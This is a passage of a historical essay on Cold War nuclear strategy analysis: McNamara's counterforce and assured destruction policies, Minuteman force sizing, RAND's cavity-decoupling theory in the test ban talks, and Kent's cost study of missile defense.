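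Brodie thought McNamara probably valued these people because he loved systems analysis. They also happened to hold a strategic philosophy that Brodie considered unrelated to it. If he was right, RAND's people were hired for their method and brought their ideas about war with them. Brodie was not neutral, since he disliked some of those ideas, above all the emphasis on conventional forces in Europe. But he knew everyone involved and had no reason to exaggerate their success.

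In the spring of 1961, Daniel Ellsberg drafted guidance for the officers who would write the next nuclear war plan, the SIOP. By his own account, he asked them to let a president spare cities, hold weapons in reserve, leave China out of a war with the Soviet Union, and avoid destroying the Soviet government's means of ordering a halt. His guidance turned Kaufmann's general argument into instructions for military planners.

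Kaufmann, meanwhile, was revising the government's formal statement of national security policy. It said the country would place "main, but not sole, reliance" on nuclear weapons, and he changed *nuclear* to *non-nuclear*. He later thought the change had been fun but silly, because it shocked the military to no purpose.

The new plan, SIOP-63, took effect in the fall of 1962. It aimed most weapons at Soviet forces and only 18 percent at cities and industry, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This is strong evidence that the group had some influence, because in less than two years identifiable people had carried the idea from a briefing to written guidance and then to a plan with new options. But the planning staff was still in Omaha under SAC's commander, and Kaufmann doubted that anyone outside it ever knew exactly what the targets were. He recalled that McNamara used to go there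 about once a month to look, but became too busy to continue.

### Athens and Ann Arbor

McNamara explained the new strategy to NATO ministers in a secret speech in Athens on May 5, 1962. The next month he gave much the same speech in public, without the classified figures, at the University of Michigan's commencement in Ann Arbor. *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011) dates its excerpts June 9, but histories usually give June 16.

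McNamara told the graduates that in a nuclear war following a major attack on NATO, the main objective should be the destruction of the enemy's forces, "not of his civilian population". He said that even after a massive surprise attack, the alliance could hold back enough striking power to destroy Soviet society, and that this would give the Soviets "the strongest imaginable incentive" not to attack American cities.

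A large part of the speech was about allies. Sparing cities could work only if one government controlled the whole campaign, since a single French or British bomb on Moscow could wreck the bargain. McNamara called small, independent nuclear forces dangerous, expensive and lacking in credibility. The French, who were building such a force, were unhappy. Many Europeans also preferred to threaten that an attack on Europe would automatically lead to total war, because they thought this more likely to prevent war altogether.

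The speech could also have worried Moscow. McNamara spoke of a "centrally controlled campaign against all of the enemy's vital nuclear capabilities", and by then both governments knew that the missile gap had favored the United States. The Soviets therefore had reason to fear an American first strike. McNamara always described a response to attack, but the Soviets also had to consider what American forces could do.

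### How many Minutemen

Counterforce gave the Air Force a way to justify more weapons, because every new Soviet base or missile was another target. Kaufmann said in his National Security Archive interview that once the new policy was official, the Air Force began to make "enormous demands". By his account, SAC wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

The Air Force's formal request was smaller but still very large. It wanted 2,300 Minutemen in silos and 300 on mobile launchers by mid-1967. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written in September 1961, proposed 900 and 100. For the next year's budget, McNamara recommended buying 100 missiles for silos, the Joint Chiefs 300, and the Air Force 600. He calculated that the Air Force and Navy proposals together would add about $10 billion over five years to the $31 billion cost of his own program and would destroy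 very little more.

His estimates for 1967, which are for a war in which the Soviets attack first, show how far this was true. The median columns are based on middling assumptions about how many American weapons would survive and work, and the pessimistic columns are based on nearly everything going badly.

| Soviet target | McNamara's force, median | Services' force, median | McNamara's force, pessimistic | Services' force, pessimistic |
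|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial floor space in cities | 79% | 79% | 68% | 68% |
| Bomber bases | 94% | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| Unprotected ICBM sites | 82% | 97% | 43% | 97% |
| Hardened ICBM sites | 7% | 25% | 1% | 5% |

The larger force would have done no more damage to Soviet cities than the smaller one, which supports McNamara. It also failed against hardened missiles, destroying only a quarter of them on the median assumptions. But on pessimistic assumptions, which McNamara considered rather improbable, it would have destroyed more than twice as large a share of the unprotected ICBM sites as the smaller force. An Air Force general who took damage limitation seriously could fairly have answered that a nuclear war was likely to go badly, and that these missiles were the ones that would kill Americans.

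The memorandum also shows how much of RAND's thinking McNamara had absorbed. He wanted forces that could strike Soviet bases after an attack while holding a protected reserve that could destroy Soviet cities "in a controlled and deliberate way". He rejected minimum deterrence because a war might start by accident, and because it would weaken the American threat to defend allies. He also rejected a "full first strike capability", partly because he thought the Soviets could defeat the attempt fairly cheaply. His other reason was arms-race stability, since he thought the Soviets would probably find such a capability intolerable and might respond with an arms race.

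Still, 1,000 missiles was a large force compared with the Soviet one. McNamara estimated that the Soviets then had 25 to 50 ICBM launchers and expected them to have 200 to 400 in mid-1964. The Air Force's estimate, the most pessimistic, was about 850. Taylor, by then Kennedy's military adviser, wrote in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that the services thought the program too small and a number of the president's own staff thought it too big.

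The dispute sharpened the next year. McNamara objected in writing that the Air Force's proposals aimed at a first-strike capability. The Joint Chiefs replied on November 20, 1962, in a memorandum quoted in another Office of the Historian *Editorial Note*. They pointed out that he had left out part of the Air Force's statement. The Air Force said it had never asked for a "full" capability that would spare the country all serious consequences. It wanted one that the Soviets would find credible, because the United States could limit the damage to levels "acceptable in light of the circumstances".

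The omission was unfair, but the full statement supports McNamara's case more than the Air Force's. A force that can attack first and limit the retaliation to an acceptable level is a first-strike capability, in the usual sense of the term. The Chiefs went on to call such a capability "both feasible and desirable". They had a serious reason, since the United States had promised to defend Europe and might have to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet armies were overrunning it. They wrote that if McNamara wanted to rule that out, he would have to pay to match the Soviets in other kinds of forces.

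The United States stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes cuts from 2,000 to 1,600 and then to 1,000, while Kaufmann remembered 1,400, then 1,200, then 1,000. He thought the final figure "came out of the hat" after negotiation. Both sides had drawn their arguments from RAND's ideas, but the number does not seem to have come from a RAND calculation.

### What RAND went on doing for the Air Force

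While former RAND analysts were resisting the Air Force's requests, others still at RAND were studying how to make counterforce work. Fred Hoffman, who had helped Wohlstetter show how to protect bombers from a first strike, led one such study. In April 1963 his group presented much of it to RAND's Air Force Advisory Group, whose members asked for a written version. The resulting report, *Counterforce and Damage-Limiting Capability in Central War, 1970* (Hoffman, Averch and colleagues, 1963, R-420-PR), examined whether the United States could keep its strategic superiority until 1970 if it tried.

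The group compared three forces the Soviets might have by 1970. Against the least protected force, the missiles and bombers the United States already planned to buy could destroy a large part of the Soviet missiles on land. But the attack would need bombers, which take hours to arrive, and missiles on Soviet submarines might still do great damage. Against a force with harder and more dispersed silos, neither the planned missiles nor a much larger number would be enough. With the best-protected force, the Soviets could do great damage whatever the United States did. The group did no calculations for this last case because they thought it too unlikely to justify despair.

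For the middle case, the group suggested that missiles report which of them had failed, so that others could take over their targets. B-52s could carry better sensors and small, accurate missiles to find and destroy silos. The group's strangest suggestion was a thermonuclear land mine that a missile would deliver near Soviet silos to keep the missiles inside from launching. The group thought these measures, combined with better defenses, offered "substantial promise" of reducing the damage the Soviets could do after an American first strike, without a significant rise in the budget.

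Hoffman and colleagues were open about meaning a first strike. They argued that a threat to retaliate deters attacks on the United States, but that only the possibility of an American first strike deters lesser aggression, such as an invasion of Europe. They added that the first-strike threat would invite a Soviet surprise attack unless the United States also had a secure second-strike force. R-420-PR therefore kept the survivable force from the basing study, but also made it the foundation for a force that could attack first.

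The report was more careful than simple advocacy for the Air Force. The group that wrote it said they could not decide whether to favor spending on secure retaliation or on damage limitation. The larger project behind it had examined American aims ranging from retaliation only to a "splendid" first strike. But the question the group answered in detail, how far an attempt to stay superior could succeed, was also the one their sponsor most wanted answered. They acknowledged that recent crises might have ended well without American superiority, but said they knew of no evidence to prove it. They had no proof of the opposite either, and were in effect asking the critics of superiority to supply the evidence.

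RAND published similar arguments long after McNamara had changed his mind. In *Counterforce, Damage-Limiting, and Deterrence*, Stewart (1967) wrote that deterrence depends on the enemy's belief that the United States is able and willing to strike first.

### Assured destruction as a ceiling

McNamara kept asking Kaufmann where to stop buying weapons. Kaufmann offered several answers, but none satisfied him, because counterforce has no natural limit. In McNamara's 1961 list of targets, the number of aim points in cities stayed at 200 from 1965 to 1967, while the number of hardened missile sites rose from a range of 200–500 to a range of 400–1,100. Planners could also add targets by choosing more aim points. Kaufmann recalled a national list of over forty thousand.

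Cities provided a limit. By Kaufmann's account, McNamara and Enthoven worked out a rule that the bombers, the land-based missiles and the submarine missiles should each be able to deliver 400 "equivalent megatons" on Soviet cities and industry. The measure allows for the fact that the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its explosive power. For a weapon of Y megatons, the usual formula is

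equivalent megatons = Y^(2/3)

A one-megaton bomb counts as 1 equivalent megaton, a ten-megaton bomb as about 4.6, and a 100-kiloton bomb as about 0.22. The rule could therefore mean 400 bombs of one megaton or more than 1,800 bombs of 100 kilotons. Beyond 400 equivalent megatons, the remaining targets were towns of about 25,000 people, and more weapons added little to the destruction.

McNamara turned to assured destruction in December 1963 and announced it in February 1965. Enthoven later wrote that McNamara judged it sufficient to be able to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. These seemingly precise percentages came from judgment and from a curve of expected damage that flattened out as warheads were added. McNamara and Enthoven could not know whether that much damage was what it took to deter a Soviet leader.

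Kaufmann called assured destruction a "white lie", meant mainly to fend off the Air Force. McNamara publicly measured American forces by the cities they could destroy, but the war plan did not change. It kept SIOP-63's options and still assigned most weapons to military targets. A force sized for assured destruction turned out to have enough warheads for the plan's targets as well.

Kaufmann was close to these decisions, but he was remembering them more than thirty years later, and "white lie" probably makes McNamara sound more cynical than he was. McNamara had tied deterrence to retaliation since his first weeks in office. Others were giving him technical reasons to doubt damage limitation, including Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who was studying its cost. By September 1967 McNamara was calling assured destruction "the very essence of the whole deterrence concept", and he still defended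 it thirty years later. He probably adopted it partly to control the budget and also came to believe in it.

Assured destruction worked for a while as a limit on the number of missiles. McNamara said in the 1967 speech that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He could use figures like these to resist almost any request for more missiles, but they gave him no reason to cut the force he already had.

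### Whether sparing cities was restraint

Supporters of counterforce thought McNamara had retreated in the wrong direction. He had first said publicly that the United States would try not to kill Soviet civilians, but he later measured its strength by how many it could kill. General Russell Dougherty, who commanded SAC in the 1970s, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* that "Force is what hurts us", and that the Air Force's philosophy had always been to find and disable that force. *In the Shadow of MAD* adds that assured destruction punishes an enemy only after he has destroyed one's own society, and does nothing to limit the damage.

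Later governments largely favored counterforce, at least in what they said. Payne (2023) defends its return to official policy and traces it through every administration since the 1970s. One of the main arguments for it was that Soviet leaders most valued their military power and political control, so threatening those would deter them better than threatening their cities.

The defenders are right that sparing cities was a form of restraint. Both sides would hold back their most destructive attacks, which might have saved tens of millions of lives if a war had come. But Kaufmann's briefing combined this restraint with a plan to gain an advantage by destroying Soviet weapons. The Air Force could use that plan to justify buying missiles in peacetime, whereas nobody would have to spare any cities until a war began. McNamara worried in 1961 that the Soviets might respond with a peacetime arms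 race, and the promise to spare cities did not reduce that risk. A Soviet leader whose missiles were in danger had the same reason to build more of them, or to fire them early, whether or not the Americans meant to spare Moscow.

By 1996 Kaufmann himself had come to doubt that avoiding cities had made the American nuclear threat much more credible, "except in a public relations standpoint". He thought the ability to stop a Soviet invasion with conventional forces had mattered far more, and that the Soviets' ability to launch one had been "wildly exaggerated".

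## Hidden underground tests and the test ban

In 1958 Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, and three colleagues began working out how a country might test a nuclear weapon in secret. They calculated that exploding it in a large underground cavity could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 300. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were about to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, and the calculation raised doubts about whether anyone could enforce it.

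Public pressure for a ban came mainly from fear of radioactive fallout. A ban would also have restrained the arms race by slowing the development of new weapons on both sides. Eisenhower and Dulles tended to support it. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the Department of Defense and the AEC, which was responsible for developing the weapons, opposed it.

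### Explosions and earthquakes

Radioactive debris reveals a nuclear test in the atmosphere. In September 1957, however, the United States set off a 1.7-kiloton explosion, called Rainier, under the Nevada desert, and all the debris stayed underground. Only seismic waves could reveal such a test from far away, and about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as Rainier's.

Experts from East and West met in Geneva in July and August 1958, a few months before the separate conference on surprise attack. They had data from only one underground nuclear test, Rainier, and they accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the first wave should move the ground up at every distant station, while an earthquake should move it down at some. A network using this method needs enough stations to detect that first small movement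 above the background noise.

The number of stations therefore depended on how small an explosion the network had to identify. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Working on an American figure, Richard Latter (Albert's brother, also at RAND) and Harold Brown of the Livermore weapons laboratory concluded that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, plus ten ships. This "Geneva system" was supposed to identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more, according to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (a comprehensive test ban treaty). Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, which the experts estimated at 20 to 100 a year.

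Negotiations on a treaty began on October 31. In January 1959 the American delegation presented data from underground tests the United States had carried out the previous October. From these data, American seismologists now thought the Geneva system could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Verification therefore looked harder even before the negotiators learned of Latter's theory.

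### The big hole

In an ordinary underground test, the bomb is "tamped", or packed tightly into the rock. The explosion crushes the rock and pushes it permanently outward, which sends strong low-frequency waves a long way. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less of the energy travels outward as seismic waves, an effect called decoupling.

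James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a panel on detection under the physicist Lloyd Berkner, which examined the theory in March 1959. Its members included Latter and Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a ban. Once the cavity is large enough for the rock to spring back, they found, making it larger does not weaken the signal further. The volume needed rises with the size of the explosion and falls if the rock can take more pressure. At a pressure of 50 atmospheres, the panel's figures give

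volume in cubic meters = 150,000 × yield in kilotons

A one-kiloton explosion would need a cavity with a radius of 33 meters. A 100-kiloton explosion would need one of 15 million cubic meters, with a radius of about 150 meters. The panel had taken a preliminary look at washing the cavity out of a large salt deposit with water, which would cost roughly $1 million per kiloton. It suggested that ice might also work and cost less.

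The panel calculated that the signal could fall by a factor of 700, but according to *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, it formally concluded only that the signal could fall "by a factor of ten or more". The panel did not know whether the walls would crack. The theory also predicted a much weaker shock in the ground than explosions in the open air had produced, and the panel could not explain the difference.

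The main trials with chemical explosives, called Cowboy, ran from December 1959 to March 1960. Engineers set off charges of 20 to 2,000 pounds in two round cavities in salt, 12 and 30 feet across. Latter (1960) reported in *Concealment of Underground Explosions* that a tamped charge in salt gave a signal about 120 times as strong as the same charge in a large enough cavity. He still preferred his estimate of 300 times, because it compared a cavity in salt with a tamped explosion in tuff, the soft volcanic rock at the Nevada test site. He thought tamped explosions gave stronger signals in tuff than in salt.

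The trials also showed that even an undersized cavity could muffle the signal. One charge exceeded the pressure limit by a factor of about 15, but its signal was about 30 times weaker than a tamped charge's. Latter concluded that a cheater could hide a 20-kiloton test in a cavity meant for one or two kilotons, and that cavities of this size already existed.

Latter's reason for preferring 300 did not hold up well. He had expected salt to weaken the signal, but in December 1961 a tamped three-kiloton explosion in New Mexico salt produced stronger signals than a five-kiloton one had in Nevada tuff. Part of the difference may have come from the rock the waves crossed to reach the stations.

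The first nuclear test of the theory, called Sterling, took place in Mississippi on December 3, 1966. The Department of Energy's *Salmon, Mississippi, Site* describes a 380-ton device suspended in a cavity in a salt dome. Sterling's reduction factor is usually quoted as about 70 relative to a tamped explosion in the same salt, so Cowboy's 120 is a fairer comparison than Latter's 300.

Latter, Martinelli and Teller (1959) noted in *A seismic scaling law for underground explosions* that distant seismic signals grow roughly in proportion to yield. Dividing the true yield by the reduction factor therefore gives roughly the yield that analysts would infer from those signals.

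| Reduction factor | Basis | Apparent yield of a 100-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | RAND's prediction | 0.33 kilotons |
| 120 | Cowboy chemical trials | 0.83 kilotons |
| About 70 | Sterling nuclear test | 1.4 kilotons |
| 10 | Berkner panel's cautious minimum | 10 kilotons |

Even with Sterling's factor, a network built to identify five-kiloton explosions would probably miss this one, so the smaller factor doesn't answer Latter's objection. A better reply is that the cavity is hard to make. In 1962 American engineers planned one for a 100-ton explosion, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building it. Sterling used a hole left by a 5.3-kiloton nuclear explosion two years earlier, and a country cheating on a ban would have had trouble hiding that first explosion. Richards and Zavales think decoupling now looks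 much less practical than it did in 1963.

### The argument in Geneva

American and British scientists, including Latter, Bethe and Killian, reviewed the problem together in 1959. They concluded that the "large hole" might defeat the Geneva system, so the system needed another look. According to the State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*, they also warned that even several years of work might not show whether the method was feasible. Intelligence services might notice the digging, and a cheater might prefer to test far out in space.

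Killian wanted to work with the Soviets to find out how much the "Latter Hole" would reduce the seismic signal from an underground test. In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, he suggested to his successor as science adviser explaining the idea to them in full and proposing agreed experiments, including nuclear ones. If the reduction was small, the negotiators could go back to designing a monitoring network, but if it was very large, they might have to drop underground tests from the treaty. The plan was sensible, but the Sterling test came seven years later, after the treaty was in force.

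Latter and Bethe officially presented the theory to the Soviets at a technical meeting in Geneva in late 1959. Bethe later recalled that the Soviets seemed stunned, since the idea implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, at first refused to discuss it. One of his colleagues then argued that a cavity would make essentially no difference, and another that it might strengthen the signal. Fedorov pointed out that Latter had written a book with Edward Teller, the physicist who led the opposition to a ban, and asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent that.

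Barth writes that the Soviets finally rejected the theory as speculation. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviets accepted it in principle but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. That objection was fair at the time, since British scientists had done only some small trials and the first major Cowboy explosion took place on December 17, the day before the meeting recessed (Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966).

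The same meeting also failed to agree on ordinary, tamped explosions. For an explosion of Y kilotons, the two sides fitted different formulas for the seismic magnitude M:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For one kiloton, log Y is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. Because smaller earthquakes are far more common, the Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year could be confused with a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets' final estimate was 3,000. Later measurements put a one-kiloton explosion at about 3.9 in Nevada and 4.45 at the main Soviet test site. The Soviets were thus more accurate about their own territory, although they had not yet tested a nuclear weapon underground there.

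### Inspections, laboratories and the treaty of 1963

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only those underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more, which American experts thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. The Soviets accepted this limit in March, provided that both sides also stopped smaller tests for the time being. Since the limit was on magnitude, not yield, the American proposal would have allowed a large test if it was set off in a cavity that weakened its signal enough, a method called decoupling. Eisenhower's government is unlikely to have made this offer if it considered decoupling a fatal danger.

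The disagreement over inspections lasted longer. The Soviets feared that inspectors would spy, and the Americans did not trust a ban without inspections. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets offered three. After the Cuban crisis, Kennedy lowered the American demand to between eight and ten, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three.

Decoupling cannot explain much of this dispute. Inspectors would visit places where the network had detected something it couldn't identify, but a well-hidden explosion might give them no site to visit. The Americans could ask for fewer inspections largely because better records had cut the estimate of Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. They would have had little reason to make such concessions if they had thought hidden tests made a ban worthless.

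Latter's theory probably did more harm in Congress. At hearings in March 1963, the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney testified that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200. Many Republicans opposed a comprehensive ban, which seemed unlikely to win the two-thirds of the Senate it needed even if the two governments agreed on inspections.

In July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban tests everywhere except underground. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on August 5. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and required no inspections. The Joint Chiefs supported it on several conditions, including an extensive program of underground tests. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, also insisted on such a program. John Foster, the director of Livermore, and Teller opposed the treaty anyway. The Senate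 approved it 80 to 19.

Livermore's opposition suggests that the laboratories' resistance did not depend on Latter's theory. Decoupling was irrelevant to a treaty that allowed underground tests, but Foster and Teller still wanted the Senate to reject it. They would surely have fought a comprehensive ban even without the theory.

The inspection dispute was therefore probably the main reason the governments failed to agree on a comprehensive ban, and the need to satisfy the laboratories and the military made a compromise harder. Decoupling added to the doubts but probably wasn't decisive. It is unclear how far the Soviets would have gone on inspections. Jacobson and Stein think American policy was never flexible or generous enough to find out.

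The limited treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Several countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. By the late 1960s, seismologists had become much better at telling explosions from earthquakes, mainly by comparing waves that travel through the Earth with waves that spread along its surface. Romney had estimated in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions, but the actual number turned out to be about zero.

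### Sound criticism or a convenient argument

Latter's defenders can fairly say that any treaty has to withstand a government that tries hard to cheat. Brown and Bethe also treated full containment as possibly the best way to hide a test in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*. Bethe wanted a ban, yet he presented the theory to the Soviets alongside Latter, which is good evidence that it was more than propaganda. The basic physics also held up in the chemical and nuclear tests.

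The theory's origins look more suspicious. Barth writes that RAND's scientists developed it at Teller's suggestion. Teller had complained that the 1958 experts ignored deliberate evasion, and he compared the problem to a contest between police and a bootlegger in which the bootlegger has the advantage. Teller and Latter both opposed a test ban, and Latter wrote his 1960 report for the AEC, which opposed one too. He reported that engineers thought cavities for 100-kiloton tests were feasible, but he didn't mention their cost or the chance that someone would notice the digging.

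According to Jacobson and Stein, skeptics inside the American government supported demands for a huge control organization partly because this let them work against a test ban treaty without attacking it openly. A theory that made control look harder would have served the same purpose.

There is good evidence that an opponent of the ban asked for this work and that another opponent led it, but no comparable evidence that they distorted the calculations. Barth found that the American scientists' instructions for the 1959 meeting did not tell them to emphasize disagreement, and he thinks their worries about detection were genuine. Motive probably influenced the choice of problem more than the calculations. As with Hoffman's counterforce study, the sponsor had reason to want the question asked, and RAND answered it seriously.

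## Missile defense, multiple warheads and limited nuclear options

In 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, led a study of what it would cost to protect Americans from a Soviet nuclear attack. Kent spent much of his later career at RAND, but he did this study for Harold Brown, then the Pentagon's director of research and engineering. He found that the Soviets could offset the protection for less than the United States would spend on it. This finding supported the case for a treaty limiting missile defense, but in 1969 Albert Wohlstetter, using much the same methods, urged the Senate to fund a missile defense.

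### The price of saving lives

In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) recalls that he first refused to join a Pentagon study of 18 separate nuclear issues. He thought several of them were really the single question of how far the United States could limit the damage from an attack. Brown agreed and told him to study that question himself.

Kent's team used census data to draw circles on a map of the United States, each with a five-mile radius and covering roughly the area a one-megaton bomb would destroy. They ranked the circles by population, and the first two were in Manhattan. They assumed that the Soviets would aim each missile where it would do the most harm and would change targets once they saw what the Americans had defended. Assuming that the Soviets would ignore the defenses would have made the defenses look much more effective than they were.

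The team considered five ways to limit damage: shelters, missile defense, bomber defense, anti-submarine warfare, and strikes on Soviet missiles and bombers at their bases. They divided the money so that the last dollar spent on each saved the same number of lives. If another million dollars spent on shelters would save more people than another million spent on interceptors, the planner should move money into shelters until the difference disappears. For 70 percent of Americans to survive, the United States would have to spend $28 billion, including $12.8 billion on missile defense and $5.2 billion on shelters.

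The Soviets could then buy more missiles. If it costs the United States two dollars to offset each dollar of new Soviet missiles, then for every $10 billion the Soviets spend, the United States must either spend another $20 billion or accept more deaths. The published study put this ratio of American to Soviet spending at 0.8 when the goal was 70 percent survival, making defense slightly cheaper than offense, and at 1.7 when the goal was 90 percent. Kent writes that the team had used the official ruble exchange rate, which made Soviet missiles look too expensive. When the team assumed that Soviet missiles cost about as much as American ones, the ratios rose to about 2 and 6, and McNamara saw these higher figures.

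The correction therefore reversed the finding at 70 percent. McNamara disliked that goal anyway because it would still leave about 60 million people dead. By Kent's account, McNamara said the United States would probably lose this race and should instead negotiate a treaty limiting nationwide defenses. Kent credits his study with fundamentally changing policy, but McNamara had begun moving toward assured destruction in December 1963, so the study probably strengthened a decision he was already making.

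It nearly cost Kent his rank. He had recommended that the United States be able to aim one warhead at each Soviet missile silo, up from none in Enthoven's plans. An Air Force general assigned to the study wanted two, and claimed that a single warhead had a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo. Kent pointed out that this undermined the general's own case. If each warhead has a chance p of destroying the silo, the second one adds

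p × (1 − p)

If each warhead has a 0.9 chance of success, as the general assumed, a second warhead raises the overall chance by only 0.09, compared with 0.24 under Kent's assumption of 0.6. The general complained to LeMay, now the Air Force chief of staff, that Kent was "selling the Air Force down the river". LeMay opened a meeting about the complaint by announcing that he intended to demote Kent to colonel, but he saw the flaw in the general's reasoning and dropped the matter.

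### McNamara's case and Kosygin's reply

By late 1966 the Soviets were building a missile defense around Moscow, the Joint Chiefs wanted to deploy an American system called Nike-X, and Congress had voted money to prepare for its production. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara advised against using Nike-X to protect cities from the Soviets. He compared a light defense, with extra interceptors around 25 cities, and a heavy one covering 50. The estimated costs were about $10 billion and $19 billion, but he expected the final bills to be 50 to 100 percent higher. The table gives his estimates of American deaths in 1976 if the Soviets struck first.

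| American defense | Deaths if the Soviets do not respond | Deaths if the Soviets add missiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 100 million |
| Light | 15 million | 90 million |
| Heavy | 10 million | 75 million |

McNamara was virtually certain that the Soviets would respond to an American missile defense, because they needed to deter an American attack just as the United States needed to deter theirs. He concluded that a defense would not meaningfully reduce the damage. The Joint Chiefs thought that saving some lives justified the expense, according to the State Department's history of the dispute. McNamara's table gives them some support, since the heavy defense still saved 25 million people after the Soviets responded. He had a good reply, which was that the defense might work much less well than the table assumed.

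The claim that offense was cheaper also depended on how many Americans the Soviets thought they had to be able to kill. If 22 million was enough, one Soviet dollar offset four American ones. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviets had to spend $1.67 for every American dollar. Kent's revised figures, however, had favored the attacker even with about 60 million dead. The two analyses assumed different Soviet weapons, so their results need not agree.

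McNamara's prediction that each side would respond to the other's defenses had better evidence behind it, because the United States was already doing so. His memorandum lists the American responses to Soviet defenses, including a new Minuteman missile with three separately aimed warheads. American intelligence also suspected that the Soviets were building a second missile defense near Tallinn, in Estonia. Planners at SAC headquarters assigned 200 warheads to destroy it, five for each of 40 suspected sites, and civilian analysts at the Pentagon called this "ridiculous".

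Kent, then head of the Air Force's own analysis office, recalls the chief of staff telling him to show that these analysts were wrong. Brown, by now the Air Force secretary, told him there must be no whitewash. Kent supposed that the United States sent 1,000 warheads against 600 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of hitting. If the planners ignored the defense, 520 warheads would reach their targets, but if they used 160 or 200 to attack it first, almost 700 of the rest would. The arithmetic was sound, but the United States had set aside 200 warheads to attack the Tallinn system, which turned out to be a defense against aircraft rather than missiles.

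Johnson asked the government's current and former science advisers and research directors for their opinion in January 1967. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists Killian, Wiesner and Brown among those present. None of the assembled experts thought a nationwide defense against a Soviet attack would work or that the government should deploy one, writes Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*

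McNamara put his argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, on June 23, 1967. That morning Kosygin had told Johnson that offensive weapons caused far more of the world's tension than missile defenses did. Over lunch McNamara urged limiting both together. Kosygin apparently thought McNamara wanted to limit only defenses, and said he would agree if they considered the whole arms race. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records that Kosygin told Johnson that afternoon he was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Kosygin had already complained that the Americans were taking a "commercial approach".

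The lunch setting did not help McNamara. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's talk. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later told the American ambassador privately that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone. The American ambassador added that lunch had broken up before McNamara finished. A letter at the National Security Archive (1967) records the ambassadors' conversation.

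But Kosygin had reasons to resist beyond any misunderstanding. A defense kills nobody unless someone attacks, so treating it as the dangerous weapon seemed odd. The United States also still had many more long-range missiles, and a freeze on both offensive and defensive weapons might have preserved its lead. McNamara's argument assumed that each government would accept its own people's vulnerability in exchange for a stable balance, which was hard for a government that had always spent heavily on defense.

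That September McNamara announced a light American missile defense anyway, supposedly against a future Chinese attack. He said there were "marginal grounds" for it. Pressure from Congress and the Joint Chiefs before the 1968 election probably influenced the decision more than concern about China did.

### The Minuteman calculation

The new system, called Sentinel, met little public opposition until the Army began buying land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renamed it Safeguard and kept most of its equipment, but changed its main purpose to protecting Minuteman silos.

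The change of purpose explains how Wohlstetter could support missile defense and still stand by the basing study. Defending American cities could take away the Soviets' ability to retaliate, while defending American missiles would only make a Soviet first strike less useful. Defending silos was therefore a way for the United States to increase stability on its own, much like the concrete shelters RAND had recommended in 1956. McNamara estimated in 1966 that a limited defense might save 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles from a heavy attack.

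But Safeguard still used Sentinel's equipment, including a few large, expensive radars that the Soviets could destroy. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the critics' central argument was that Safeguard could not protect Minuteman missiles even if the missiles needed protecting. Soviet planners might also have worried that the radars could one day support a defense of cities.

Wohlstetter and the critics also disagreed about how many American Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack. The Pentagon expected the Soviets to have 420 to 500 large SS-9 missiles by 1975, perhaps with several warheads each. George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had worked on arms control in government, testified that about a quarter of the Minuteman missiles would survive an attack by such a force. Wohlstetter calculated that only 5 percent would.

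A simplified example, which comes from neither man, shows how easily such a gap can arise. Suppose 500 Soviet missiles carry three warheads each and attack 1,000 silos. A fifth of the missiles fail, and each warhead that arrives has a 95 percent chance of destroying its silo. If the Soviets assign the warheads in advance, two to half the silos and one to the rest, about 15 percent of the silos survive. If they can see which missiles failed and quickly retarget others to replace them, only about 4 percent survive. With 250 missiles, about 43 percent survive even with this retargeting.

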